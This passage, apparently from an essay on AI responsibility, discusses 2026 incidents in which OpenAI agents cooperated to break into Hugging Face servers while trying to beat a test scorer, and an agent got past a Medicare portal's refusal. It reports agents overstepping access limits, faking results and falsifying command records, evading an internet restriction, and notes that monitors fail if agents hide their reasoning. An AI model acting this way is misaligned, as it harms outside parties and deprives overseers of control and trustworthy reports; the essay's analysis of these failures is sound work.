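The evidence about motives is also weaker than the quotations suggest. Wijk and colleagues had far too much text for three people to read, so they had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. It classified 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour as looking for information about the scorer, but the investigators did not have time to check this carefully. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading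 about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### The Medicare portal

The other case began with a request to research medical spending, so a test like ExploitGym, in which agents are told to hack, does not seem to be the whole problem.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents that the Australian government released in November. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the portal refused the agent's request, but the agent got around the refusal. It read some of the system's internal files and left a small test file on the server.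 OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister said the portal held only aggregated statistics.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI saying its models "took actions we did not intend" while trying to look up answers. This again sounds like the effective pursuit of an objective. A human researcher would normally take a refusal to mean they may not have the files, whereas a program trained to find answers may treat it like a broken link. Much less is public about this agent's reasoning than about the July attack, so it is unclear whether it failed to recognise a prohibition or recognised it and went ahead anyway.

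The delay in reporting the breach caused much of the anger. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not tell the Australians until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unnoticed for a day and a half. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He also said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach. By December the incident had led to a taskforce and a rapid review, and had strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

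No one suggested punishing the agents in either case. This fits well with Searle's view of responsibility and with his point about malice. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, but Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's own report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

### What the sceptics say

Floridi does not seem to have published a view on either incident. But the Oxford philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo, who has often written with him, discussed the July attack in an Adnkronos interview, *AI e hacker*. She objected to describing agents as liking to deceive or working under pressure, because this shifts the blame from companies to machines. She compared it to saying that a badly behaved dog acts entirely on its own, as if nobody had trained it.

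Stefano Epifani, who heads an Italian foundation for digital sustainability, made a similar complaint about reports that an OpenAI agent had "decided" to steal credentials. In Adnkronos' *ChatGPT e l’AI ribelle, Epifani*, he says that such an agent only looks for the most effective route to its assigned result. If it takes a route it shouldn't, he blames the safeguards that failed to block it and the people responsible for them.

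Both are right that the companies are responsible. But inadequate safeguards explain only why nothing stopped the agents, and a full account must also explain why the agents tried to do these things. Taddeo recognises this. She thinks agents will routinely do things their designers did not foresee, and that their behaviour is much harder to predict once several work together with internet access. Her comparison with a dog also supports taking the agents' tendencies seriously, because someone responsible for a dog should know what it tends to do.

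The journalist Enrico Pedemonte argues in *L'IA e il marketing del catastrofismo* that leading American laboratories play up the dangers of AI to protect their position, partly by suggesting that freely available Chinese models are easier to misuse. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna take a similar view in *The AI Con* (2025), which treats fears of runaway machines as another form of hype. They think these fears distract people from the harm that companies and governments already do with the technology.

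OpenAI's report does warn that other models, including open-source ones, will soon have similar abilities. But a company may have a commercial reason to publicise a real danger. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted its part, so OpenAI did not invent it. The Australian case also fits Pedemonte's theory badly, because a company that wanted to advertise how dangerous its agents were is unlikely to have waited until September and then written to a general inbox.

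The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different reason for doubting that AI will escape human control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect it to spread gradually, as electricity did, which would leave people time to adapt. They think safety depends largely on how people deploy a system, and that ordinary engineering measures, such as limiting a program's permissions and monitoring what it does, can provide much of the protection needed.

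The July attack supports their point about engineering, since OpenAI had a monitor that might have prevented the break-in but wasn't using it. The attack fits less well with the view that the risk lies mainly in deployment, because OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of it, and Hugging Face was harmed without having chosen to use that model. Customers can refuse to buy an unreliable product, but that does not protect people from a product that is still being tested.

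### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that machines far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. Like Russell's argument about the coffee robot, theirs does not require the machines to be conscious. When they say a machine wants something, they mean only that it keeps steering towards some result and finds ways round obstacles. They also argue that because developers train modern AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, nobody chooses exactly what a system will end up pursuing.

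One of their examples resembles the July attack. In a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's model o1, a target computer had failed to start, which should have made the task impossible. The model found a way into the system that ran the test, started the target itself and made it output the flag. In the July attack, two years later, hundreds of agents cooperated and went outside the company.

The 2026 cases support the part of this argument about training. OpenAI's agents learned habits that the company had not chosen, and these were effective enough to defeat another company's security. The cases give much less support to the prediction that everyone will die. In July the agents were trying to pass a test. They often wrote about getting past automatic security checks but rarely about hiding from people, and their activity dwindled after many of their runs ended. A few agents refused to take part.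 One asked the others whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person.

These agents might have behaved worse in other circumstances, but Wijk and colleagues' agreed terms did not cover that question. Their figures also do not show how common such behaviour is. Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, over 90 per cent joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most a few per cent of them attacked Hugging Face. The agents that found the board were mostly already looking for a way to cheat, so the 90 per cent figure is a poor guide to agents in general. The lower figure is no better as a guide to agents that encounter such a board.

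However, none of the agents warned a human. A search of the transcripts found between three and six that even considered it. One wrote that reporting exposed passwords was not its task, and others wrote that they had no way to report what they had found, though they had not looked for one. An employee who discovered seven hundred colleagues breaking into another company would have more options, and hopefully at least one employee would use them.

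### Precautions that do not depend on minds

People who disagree about this still recommend many of the same precautions. Taddeo wants standards for testing, including rules on how agents may communicate and a ban on giving them internet credentials during tests. OpenAI says it is isolating its test computers more strictly. It now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model this capable with access to tools. It is also changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

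METR wants companies to keep track of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of a test or faked results. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models and examine their training data. Narayanan and Kapoor could support this as ordinary accident investigation. Yudkowsky and Soares could also support it, but think it far too little.

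Floridi's general advice is to keep people in command, so that they set the goals, judge the results and answer for them. In his October interview with Adnkronos, he distinguished this from merely keeping people "in the loop", where they approve what a system proposes and, after a thousand approvals, will click without looking. He said people can delegate the execution of a task but never the responsibility for it.

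This is sensible, but the July attack suggests it will be hard. The agents left about 1.2 million entries on their message board in less than two weeks, most of them fragments of files. If trained investigators needed AI to read the records afterwards, nobody could have supervised the agents by reading along. People will have to command agents through other programs. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It eventually wants the shutdown to be automatic, and somebody will then have to answer for the program that triggers it.

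People who agree that the developer is responsible can also disagree about how far its liability should go. A company might argue that it took reasonable care and that nobody could have predicted what its agents would do. Many legal systems make a dog's owner pay for a bite without proof that the owner was careless. A similar rule for agents would give companies a reason to look for problems before they caused harm, though it might also discourage small firms and harmless uses. Courts could apply this rule, or one that requires proof of carelessness, without deciding whether an agent understands anything.

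### Whether to slow down

The sharpest practical disagreement is over how fast to develop AI. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some training of models it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic, the rival that makes Claude, also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working within AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation.

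The pauses and the essay show that some people running these companies thought development was getting ahead of the safeguards, though they may have been wrong. A company may also stop a training run because it fears lawsuits or wants to fix its security.

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on developing more powerful systems, not just a pause, because they expect the first failure of a superintelligent machine to leave no survivors to learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better able to withstand accidents and misuse, and they worry that confining AI to a few trusted organisations would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Floridi said in September that people should adopt AI intelligently and critically rather than try to hold it back. In November, in Italpress' *IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati”* (2026), he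 accepted that some fear of such a powerful tool was healthy, and named control, data and the environment as the real worries.

This dispute depends much more on whether safeguards can improve as fast as agents get better at evading them than on whether machines have minds. OpenAI's figures give some reason for optimism. In a later test, using the same instructions and surrounding software as the public version of ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But the success of OpenAI's monitor on the July records is less impressive than it sounds, because the company had used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring.

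Such a monitor also depends on agents writing down what they are about to do. In July the agents put a lot of effort into falsifying the records of their commands, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain small faked passages, but they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. If later models disguised their reasoning, the monitor would be much less useful.

On 20 September, after OpenAI tightened its controls, an agent in training got past a restriction on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work with its most capable models. People who want to slow AI development can say that the new safeguards failed within weeks. Their opponents can answer that OpenAI caught this breach within days, after taking almost two months to notice the Medicare breach.
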